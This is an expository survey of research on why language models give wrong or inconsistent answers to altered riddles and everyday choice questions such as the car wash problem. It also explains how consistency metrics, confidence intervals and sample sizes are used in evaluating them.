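### Noticing the change and overruling it

A model's reply can mention a change to a puzzle and still give the answer to the original. In one classic puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random and walk along the edges. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In a *PHANTOM RECALL* variant, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. One of them wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick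 a direction". The phrase does look like a mistake, and a careful person might have corrected it the same way.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found the same behaviour where the wording was clear. They wrote 80 simplified puzzle questions based on ten well-known puzzles and altered some contest mathematics problems. One question is about a pair of rabbits that are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model replaced this with "temporarily infertile" and calculated the growing population of the original puzzle, which follows the Fibonacci sequence. Another prompt included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the classic task of moving discs between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

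Jang and colleagues call this "reasoning rigidity". They distinguish it from sensitivity to small changes in a prompt because the model understands the condition but overrides it. They sort the failures into three types: reading too much into the question, distrusting it, and attending to only part of it.

One study tested whether models misunderstand the altered condition or understand it and then override it. It used a language model to check the first 15 paragraphs of each chain of working for signs that the model had understood the condition, then measured accuracy only on the answers that passed. On 34 altered contest problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B showed signs of understanding the condition 82% of the time, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a similar model without long reasoning. Among the answers that passed the check, QwQ-32B was right only 49% of the time, compared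 with 59% for the other model. The margin of error on each accuracy figure is about seven or eight percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance, but both models often failed even after understanding the question.

### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, the most recent of these tests, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2026 on 30 riddles from the internet, after removing the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

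Nine models answered each riddle ten times at a temperature of 1, with thinking mode off. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to work through the riddle. On average, 84.9% of the models' answers to the original riddles were correct, compared with 50.7% for the altered ones. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles came from answering as if the riddle contained a trick when it didn't.

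The researchers also tested directly whether the models had memorized the original riddles, by giving each model the first 40% of each one and asking it to continue word for word.

| Model | Originals reproduced almost word for word (%) | Originals, right (%) | Altered riddles, right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
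| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |

The better a model remembered a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall went with 43% higher odds on the original and 24% lower odds on the altered version. This finding links the errors to memory of individual texts, a link that the results on the retold puzzles only suggested.

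A model that remembers a riddle can still solve an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst on the altered riddles, although it had correctly recommended driving in all ten of Opper's repeated car wash calls, so doing well on one kind of misleading question doesn't reliably predict doing well on another.

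Expecting a trick is arguably reasonable, because nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains one. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this may be rational in a statistical sense, but argue that the models still fail to check whether the question in front of them needs a trick. The prevalence of tricks may explain how the habit arises, but it doesn't help a user who meant the question literally.

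The researchers also gave 100 adults six riddles each. The adults got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right, the opposite of the models' pattern. But the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so these people had no remembered solution to mislead them, while the models often did. A fairer comparison would test people who know the original well. Some of them might also answer "the horse is called Sunday" before noticing that the cowboy left on Monday.

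### Always wrong, or wrong some of the time?

Malek et al. and Mukhopadhyay et al. report whether a model solved each variant, but not how often its answer changes when it gets the same variant again.

Fascendini and colleagues collected ten answers to every riddle but report only combined accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6% on the altered riddles, so it may have always solved about ten of the 30 and always failed the rest, or it may have solved each of them about a third of the time. The researchers have put their data online, so anyone can count how many of the 30 riddles the same model answered both correctly and incorrectly.

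## What tips a model towards one answer or the other?

Before a model writes "walk" or "drive", it gives each word a probability, and the gap between the two determines how often repeated samples agree. Sampling can only estimate that gap, but researchers can read the probabilities directly in open models, which anyone can download and run. Li and colleagues did this for the car wash question, then tested for the same kind of mistake in hundreds of other everyday choices.

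### A score for walking against driving

They define a score *s* as the difference between two natural logarithms:

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score *s* favours walking and a negative one favours driving. If the model has to reply with one of the two words, the probability of "walk" is 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)). A score of 0 therefore gives an even split, 2.2 gives 90% "walk", and −2.2 gives 90% "drive".

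The same change in score matters much more when the score is near zero. Going from 0 to 2.2 raises the chance of "walk" from 50% to 90%, while going from 5.9 to 8.1 raises it from 99.7% to 99.97%. A model whose score is near zero therefore gives varying answers to the same question, and a slight rewording can change its usual answer. When the score is far from zero, the model gives the same answer nearly every time, whether it is right or wrong.

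To get the score, Li and colleagues gave a model the question, started its reply with "Final:", and computed the probability of each possible next word. The model didn't generate any text, so a given prompt always gets the same score. They averaged the scores for six wordings of the question, with the car wash 100 metres away. The last two columns below are calculated from these averages, assuming the model has to answer in one word at a temperature of 1.

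| Model | Average score | Chance of "walk" (%) | Chance that ten samples all agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | 99.9999 | Over 99.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | 99.9994 | Over 99.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 99.7 | 97 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 99.1 | 91 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 91 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 90 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 8 | 42 |

Six of the seven models preferred "walk" on all six wordings, but users would see "drive" at very different rates. Qwen3-4B would say it about once in a million tries and Qwen3.5-27B once in ten, so someone who asked Qwen3.5-27B ten times would probably see both answers. Lowering the temperature would hide some of this variation, because sampling divides the score by the temperature, and a smaller divisor strengthens the model's preference.

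### How the answer changes with distance

Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense for a short trip and driving for a long one. If the need to bring the car determined the models' answers, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance and hardly change.

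The car wash score fell with distance much as the coffee score did, and the two curves had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.97. The need to bring the car lowered the score by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points, depending on the model.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Average shift | First distance favouring "drive", coffee | First distance favouring "drive", car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
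| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

The need to have the car there does affect the models' answers, but only as one factor added to the distance. The models are most likely to answer "walk" when the trip is short, and become less likely to as it gets longer. At some distance in between, the score is zero and the model would give both answers about equally often. Whether a tester finds a model consistent can therefore depend on the distance in the question.

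Li and colleagues loosely describe the shift as roughly constant, but for Qwen3-8B it is 8.8 points at 10 metres, compared with an average of 4.9. The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate well. The safer conclusion is that the need for the car lowers the curve without flattening it.

Hiding parts of the question produced similar results. When the researchers blanked out or changed the distance, every model moved towards "drive". Changing the purpose of the trip usually had a smaller effect, and not always in the expected direction. The size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement words, so the researchers rely on the distance test instead.

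Li and colleagues repeated the test with a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away. Across all three errands, the six models that failed the car wash question answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The tyre example is a poor one because the user has a flat tyre, and elsewhere in the paper Li and colleagues list driving on a flat tyre as a mistake.

A hidden requirement can also outweigh the tempting detail. In another test, researchers varied the price of a cheaper business that could not provide the service the user needed. Five of six models chose the right business at every price, although their scores still moved with the price.

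### Why GPT-OSS-120B gets it right

GPT-OSS-120B preferred "drive" on all six wordings of the car wash question, so it would pass an ordinary test, but its answers about a coffee shop make it doubtful that it understands the problem. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, its score was only +0.9, which means a 29% chance of recommending the car. Because it leans so weakly towards walking in general, a shift of 2.5 points is enough to produce the right answer for the car wash. Qwen3.5-27B shifted by almost as much, 2.4 points, but got the question wrong.

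Its advantage also disappeared when it wrote its own answers. In the researchers' larger test, described below, it correctly answered only 31.7% of questions of the car wash type, the second-lowest share among 14 models. In Opper's test, it was right in one of ten calls.

The scores probably differ from the models' usual answers mainly because they measure a model's preference before it reasons. GPT-OSS-120B normally writes out some working before it answers, and the "Final:" prompt skips that step. GPT-OSS-20B's score favoured walking to a coffee shop even 100 kilometres away, which the model would probably not recommend if it reasoned first. The scores are good evidence of what pushes a model towards one answer or the other, but they do not reliably predict its answer after reasoning.

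### 500 everyday choices

To see how widespread the mistake is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts, of which 142 were basic questions with a hidden requirement. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times in their own words, and another language model graded the answers. On the 142 questions, the average model was right 84.2% of the time, but the results varied with the type of requirement:

| Hidden requirement | Example of a mistake | Right answers (%) |
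|---|---|---|
| An object has to be at the destination | Walking to the car wash | 61.5 |
| The method has to be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa home on foot | 91.0 |
| A precondition has to hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3 |
| The business has to offer the service | Going to a petrol station for a tyre repair | 83.9 |
| A step or time window has to fit | Going to a shop that is closed | 81.7 |

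Questions about an object's location were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. For 19 scenarios, the researchers also varied the strength of the tempting detail, for example by placing a car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong detail to 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one. This matches the result of the distance test, and here the models were free to reason.

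Models often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. The average model was right in all ten samples on 69.3% of the 142 questions, while its overall accuracy was 84.2%. The difference comes from questions it got right only some of the time. Each of those can add at most nine right answers out of ten, so at least 16% of the questions must have had mixed results. Some of this variation may be due to grading errors, since two human annotators agreed with the grader about 90% of the time.

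### When driving is the wrong answer

A model that always recommends driving will do so even for a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, which does not require a car. Li and colleagues' 100 matched pairs reveal this habit because one small edit removes the hidden requirement for a car and reverses the sensible choice.

*Selectivity* is how often a model makes the choice that satisfies a requirement when the requirement applies, minus how often it makes the same choice when the requirement is removed. A model that always says "drive" has rates of 100% and 100%, so its selectivity is zero. A model that always says "walk" also scores zero, while a perfect model scores 1.

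| Model | Acts on the requirement when it applies (%) | Acts on it when it doesn't apply (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96 | 12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99 | 19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90 | 25 | 0.653 |
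| GPT-OSS-120B | 87 | 24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 0.410 |

Each of the ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than it missed one that was present. The usual test includes only questions where the requirement applies, so it overstates how well all ten perform. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on such a test but fourth on selectivity.

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, but the gap is uncertain for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose margins of error include the human score. The way the researchers chose the questions also inflates the human score.

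Selectivity counts both mistakes the same, although they rarely matter equally to the user. Driving to buy a gift card still gets the user the gift card, while walking to have a car washed wastes the trip. A cautious model may therefore give more useful advice than its selectivity suggests. Selectivity is better suited to its purpose of measuring whether the answer depends on the requirement.

The researchers also tried adding a clause to the questions. Telling the model that a couch is "far too heavy to carry" raised accuracy by up to 16 percentage points (for Llama 4 Scout). An irrelevant clause about the couch's grey cover made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the information rather than the added length.

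Grading the pairs with a language model can create the error that the test is meant to detect. When GPT-5.4 graded answers with a note about the original requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where that requirement no longer applied. With a neutral note, it made no mistakes. The main results avoid this problem because the models chose between two labelled options and a simple program read the choice.

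### Most failures on the pairs were stable

Each question was sampled seven times. Calculations from the published figures show that, on questions they got right no more than four times, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models gave the right answer less than 5% of the time. They nearly always repeated their wrong answers, as a model with a score far from zero does.

The share was between 25% and 30% for DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, so their answers did vary. All three are reasoning models, and random choices while they reasoned may have changed some verdicts. This randomness can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasons before answering and its share was only about 9%.

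As another sign of stability, Li and colleagues report that nearly every question had a majority answer. This shows very little, because seven samples with two options always produce a majority unless some are missing.

### Numbers that invite a calculation

Wu and colleagues use the term *salience bias* for a model's tendency to work with the eye-catching details of a question and overlook what the task requires. Their July 2026 test hides four kinds of impossible premise among numbers: a tool that can't do the job, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water; an unsuitable setting, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water; an impossible order of events, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain; and an invalid substitute, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes.

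Eight of the 12 models avoided the trap in fewer than 30% of cases. They failed more often on questions with more numbers, with all four kinds of trap. This pattern fits the finding that a stronger cue makes the car wash mistake more likely, but questions with more numbers may also be harder in other ways.

Many answers mentioned the problem and then carried on with the task. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did this in 86.2% of the cases where it recognised the trap and didn't refuse immediately, and Kimi K2 did so in 81.8%. Both figures fall to just over 60% when immediate refusals are included.

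The researchers conclude that models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. They took cases where four models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and asked the questions again without the misleading context. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. This is convincing for those cases, but the models had already shown the knowledge by mentioning the problem. The experiment did not cover answers that did not mention the problem, which made up between 29% and 60% of each model's total. Some of those may reflect gaps in knowledge.

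### Single words that change the result

When a model writes out its working, its preference can change from one word to the next. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* includes a Claude answer to the car wash question that began with the wrong verdict, "Short answer: Walk." The prompt had told the model to put its main point first. The answer then explained that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. This later reasoning contradicts the opening verdict, although Jo describes it as a justification.

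In other cases, one common word or punctuation mark leads the model to leave out part of the problem. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes Llama-3.2-3B answering an arithmetic question about a birthday party. The model wrote "There are 4 friends" and then a comma, and went on to leave out the person whose birthday it was. When the researchers reduced the model's general preference for common words and punctuation, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted everyone, and got the right answer. The model always chose its most likely next word in this experiment, so without the change it would have made the same mistake every time. The paper presents only three such cases, as illustrations.

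In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for these turning points. They had seven small models each solve 230 mathematics problems once, then generated 64 continuations from every position in each solution. A token is a *cliff token* if the share of continuations reaching the right answer drops there by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error. For example, a drop from 0.50 to 0.25 is just large enough to count.

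In one solution, Llama-3.1-8B had to add up the different prime factors of 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a second 7 instead of the 3 and answered 22 instead of 25. The model could still have solved the problem before it wrote that 7, but most continuations after it were wrong.

The researchers then took the wrong solutions that contained a cliff token and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first such token. For Llama-3.1-8B on school arithmetic, 60% of the continuations from before the token were right, compared with 23% from after it. The new continuations are important because a search through thousands of tokens will find some large drops by chance.

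Ko and colleagues sort cliff tokens by how likely the model was to write them. Some are unlucky draws, where a more likely word was available. These made up 62% of cliff tokens for Llama-3.2-1B and 53% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 18% for Qwen3-8B. Others, to which the model gave a probability above 99%, made up a greater share in the larger models of both families. The researchers conclude that errors become less random as models grow.

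That conclusion has a mathematical problem. If a model writes a particular word 99% of the time, then 99% of the continuations from just before the word will start with it. The true success rates before and after the word can therefore differ by at most one percentage point, but only drops of at least 18 points count as cliffs. Any cliff at a word the model was almost certain to write must be a sampling error or another measurement artefact. Such cliffs made up 48% of those found for Qwen3-8B.

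A real turning point needs a plausible alternative, so it can explain why a model's answers vary but not why a model always gives the same wrong answer. A model that always fails may have no turning point. On 30 hard contest problems, Llama-3.2-1B's chance of success stayed below 5% throughout, and the researchers found no cliffs (sudden changes in that chance).

Models can also recover after a cliff token, where the chance of success drops sharply. About a third of the solutions with a cliff token still ended in the right answer. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The chance rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. Neither drop occurred at the arithmetic mistake, so a reader looking for the first false statement would have missed both.

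Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, found similar jumps in longer solutions to contest problems. Of the solutions in which the reasoning model Qwen3-32B reached the correct answer, 36% contained a sharp rise in the chance of success and 18% contained a sharp drop. Some rises came with a useful idea, such as noticing a symmetry, while others came at steps that looked trivial. The drops often marked the start of an unproductive approach.

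Whole sentences can have the same effect. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) reports that the most influential ones usually set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step. However, *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait" and "alternatively", are more common in reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. This is probably because models write them when they are already in difficulty, in which case removing the words would not remove the errors.

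## How is inconsistency measured, and how many samples are enough?

Most testers can't see the probabilities behind a model's answers, so they ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. They can turn those counts into several measures, and the same model can look dependable on one and erratic on another. Every measure also has a margin of error, which is wide for the five or ten samples testers usually collect.

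### Measures of consistency

Suppose a puzzle has two possible verdicts and a model's success rate *p* is 0.7. Its *mean accuracy*, the share of right answers over many samples, is 0.7. The other common measures also follow from *p*:

- *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For three samples, it is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973.
- *pass^k* ("pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* samples are right, *p*ᵏ. For three samples, it is 0.7³ = 0.343.
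- *Pairwise disagreement* is the chance that two samples give different verdicts, 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.42.
- *Agreement with the modal answer* is the share of samples that give the model's most common verdict. It is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, here 0.7.
- *Outcome consistency* is (2*p* − 1)² = 0.16. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use this measure because it runs from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for a model whose result never changes. It equals 1 minus twice the pairwise disagreement.

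| Success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 | Pairwise disagreement | Agreement with modal answer | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.657 | 0.027 | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.973 | 0.343 | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.9999 | 0.857 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last three columns are the same for a model that is always wrong as for one that is always right. The 33 models that wrongly recommended walking to the car wash in all ten of Opper's repeated calls would get a perfect consistency score. A consistency score therefore means little without the model's accuracy. Even both figures together can mislead if a model always says "drive", so Li and colleagues scored matched pairs of questions.

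When a puzzle has more than two possible answers, a model can have perfect outcome consistency even though its answers vary. If the right answer is 7 and a model answers 4, 5 or 6 equally often, two of its answers will differ two times out of three. Its outcome consistency is still 1, because that measure records only whether each answer is right, and all of them are wrong.

### Right at least once or right every time

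The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on how the answers will be used. Programmers use pass@k because they can test each piece of generated code automatically and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work that has to succeed every time. A high pass@k doesn't help a user who asks a chatbot one question and can't check the answer.

*τ-bench* also gives formulas for estimating both measures from *c* right answers in *n* samples. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* answers, chosen from the *n*, in which every answer is right. With 7 right answers out of 10, there are 120 groups of three, and 35 of them contain only right answers, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.29. Only one group contains three wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.99. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.7 overestimates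 pass^3 on average, and here it gives 0.34.

The two measures can differ widely for current models. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026), which tests agents on analytical tasks with several stages, reports a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312 for GLM-5.3-Flash on one group of 48 tasks. The model therefore succeeded at least once on 26 tasks but all three times on only 15, so its result varied between attempts on 11 tasks. On a different group of 18 tasks, it failed all three attempts at each task.

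Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model supported it. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs can differ more.

Their measure comes out too high when there are few runs. A model that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2, because five attempts cannot split evenly. A model with a success rate of 0.7 averages 0.33 instead of 0.16. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable, and these models were probably even less consistent than reported.

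### The margin of error on ten samples

The *standard error*, the usual measure of uncertainty, is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For answers scored right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed share of right answers and *n* is the number of answers. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For 7 right answers out of 10, the standard error is √(0.21/10) = 0.145, and the interval runs from 42% to 98%.

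This formula is unreliable for small samples. If a model gets 10 answers out of 10 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true success rate were certain to be 100%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. In the paper's simulations, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 data points, and less often with fewer.

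The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method, instead includes all the success rates that could reasonably have produced the result. A model with a success rate of 69.2% gets ten right out of ten with probability 0.692¹⁰ = 0.025. A lower success rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so 69% is the lower limit. The Wilson interval is an approximation that is usually a little narrower.

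| Right answers in ten | Usual formula (%) | Wilson (%) | Exact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 to 100 | 72 to 100 | 69 to 100 |
| 9 | 71 to 109 | 60 to 98 | 55 to 99.7 |
| 7 | 42 to 98 | 40 to 89 | 35 to 93 |
| 5 | 19 to 81 | 24 to 76 | 19 to 81 |
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 28 | 0 to 31 |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every success rate as equally likely, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. The choice hardly matters for a claim about a single puzzle, because under any of these methods a model that gets all ten answers right could still fail one time in four, and one that gets all ten wrong could still succeed that often.

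Miller recommends the usual formula for tests with many questions, so the disagreement with Bowyer and colleagues is mainly about how many are enough. Ten samples of one puzzle are too few on either view.

### How many samples are enough?

For a margin of error *m* at 95% confidence, the number of samples needed is about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*², where *p* is the success rate. This number is highest when *p* is 50%. At that rate, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.25/0.0025 ≈ 384.2, or 385 samples. At a success rate of 70%, 323 are enough. Halving the margin requires four times as many samples.

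Many claims need far fewer than 385 samples, because they don't depend on the exact success rate.

| Aim | Samples of one prompt |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing both verdicts from a model with a success rate of 0.7 | 9 |
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one error from a model that is wrong 5% of the time | 59 |
| Showing that the success rate is at least 95%, if every answer is right | 72 |
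| Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 points | 97 |
| Estimating a rate near 50% to within 5 points | 385 |

Ten samples will usually reveal a model that often changes its answer, but they can easily miss one that rarely does. For example, a model with a success rate of 0.95 gives ten right answers in a row about 60% of the time.

Comparing two models is hard because both scores are uncertain. In Opper's car wash test, Claude Opus 4.6 was right ten times out of ten and GPT-5 seven. If the three wrong answers had fallen at random among the two models' 20 calls, all three would have gone to the same model 21% of the time, so the test is weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 is better at this question. Kimi K2.5 was right only five times, and the same calculation comparing it with Claude Opus 4.6 gives about 3%, which is stronger evidence of a difference. Reliably distinguishing a model that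 is right 50% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time takes nearly 400 samples from each.

Few samples are enough to detect a large effect. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on one version of the Alice puzzle and almost always right on another, so even ten samples of each would have shown the difference.

### A coin flip on every puzzle, or certainty on half of them

A model that averages 50% on a set of puzzles may be guessing on all of them, or it may solve half of them every time and never solve the rest. A single run through the puzzles gives the same expected score in both cases.

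The difference lies in where the variation comes from. If a tester picks a puzzle at random and takes one answer, the variance of the score is *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the average success rate. This total has two parts:

total variance = variance of the success rates between puzzles + average of *p*(1 − *p*) within puzzles

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variance between puzzles "data noise" and the variance within them "prediction noise". The following table compares three imaginary models on a set of 100 puzzles. Each averages 50% and has a total variance of 0.25.

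| Model's success rates | Variance between puzzles | Variance between runs | Two answers to one puzzle differ (%) | Puzzles right ten times out of ten (%) | Standard deviation of the total score between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every puzzle | 0 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.1 | 5 points |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 33 | 9 | 4.1 points |
| 1 on half, 0 on the other half | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 points |

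GPT-4's results on versions 3 and 4 of the Alice puzzle, taken together, resemble the last row.

The relevant part of the variance depends on the claim. Wang points out that someone interested only in a specific set of questions, such as the published questions of a driving test, needs to consider just the variation between runs. The same is true for someone claiming that a model fails one specific riddle. Anyone claiming that models are bad at altered riddles in general must also account for the choice of riddles, because another set might have been easier.

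More samples of the same puzzles can't remove that second uncertainty. Miller works out an example in which success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in the middle row of the table. Taking two samples of each question instead of one cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, four samples cut it by half, and six cut it by five ninths. No number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. After the first few samples of each question, testing new questions reduces the variance more than sampling the same ones again.

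Treating every answer as a separate piece of evidence understates the uncertainty in a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a tester takes 100 samples of each of ten puzzles, and the model always solves five and never solves the other five. Counting these as 1,000 independent answers gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. But the tester has learned about only ten puzzles, so the correct standard error for accuracy on puzzles of this type is about 16 points.

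Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. If the model answers in a single word and its success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero turns every rate above 0.5 into 1 and every rate below it into 0. The variation between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the score is a less reliable guide to how the model would do on other questions.

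Wang found that, when comparing models, variation between runs was usually a larger problem than data noise, the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. Two models tend to do badly on the same questions, so comparing them question by question cancels much of the data noise. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, a simple comparison of two scores can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question and averaging several answers to each question can detect a difference of 2 to 4 points.

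### Stable totals and unstable answers

A benchmark's total score can hide changes in individual answers, as in the tests at temperature zero. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, presented at the AAAI conference. They asked open models multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge test and a medical one, repeating each question ten times, and counted a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. Small models (2 to 10 billion parameters) were typically consistent on 50% to 85% of questions. Models with 50 to 80 billion parameters did much better.

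The preprint, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), gives figures for individual models on the general-knowledge test:

| Model and temperature | Average accuracy (%) | Consistent and right (%) | Consistent and wrong (%) | Not consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 0.3 | 64.5 | 58 | 22 | 21 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 1.0 | 61.6 | 43 | 7 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0.3 | 80.5 | 80 | 18 | 2 |
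| Llama 3.3 70B, 1.0 | 80.5 | 78 | 16 | 6 |

At a temperature of 1.0, the small Llama model failed the consistency test on half of the questions, yet its total score had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points between runs. The larger model rarely changed its answers, but nearly all its errors were consistent ones. Raising the small model's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut its consistently wrong answers from 22% to 7%, mostly by making them inconsistent. (The preprint's table contains some obvious misprints, including a share of 104%, but these four rows add up correctly apart from rounding.)

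Pinhanez and colleagues treat nine matching answers out of ten as equivalent to a success rate of 99%. This is too generous, because a model that gives its usual answer only 80% of the time will still produce at least nine matching answers in 38% of tests. Some of the questions they counted as consistent were therefore probably not. They also limited each reply to three tokens, so the models had to pick a letter without writing out any reasoning, and the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

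Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) found similarly steady total scores with newer models in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*. They used 993 practice questions for an exam on Scrum, a set of rules for organising software teams. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 each answered all the questions five times with each of three prompts. For each model and prompt, the best and worst runs differed by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

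The researchers call this low variability, but they report only how much the totals changed, which is weak evidence of how consistent the answers to individual questions were. If a model had an independent 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and always gave the same answers to the other 893, its total would have a standard deviation of 5 questions, or 0.5 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's largest standard deviation was 0.58 points, so its answers could easily have varied on 100 questions or more. Gemini 3 Flash's smallest was 0.10 points, which would fit only about four such questions. Both estimates are rough because they come from five runs.

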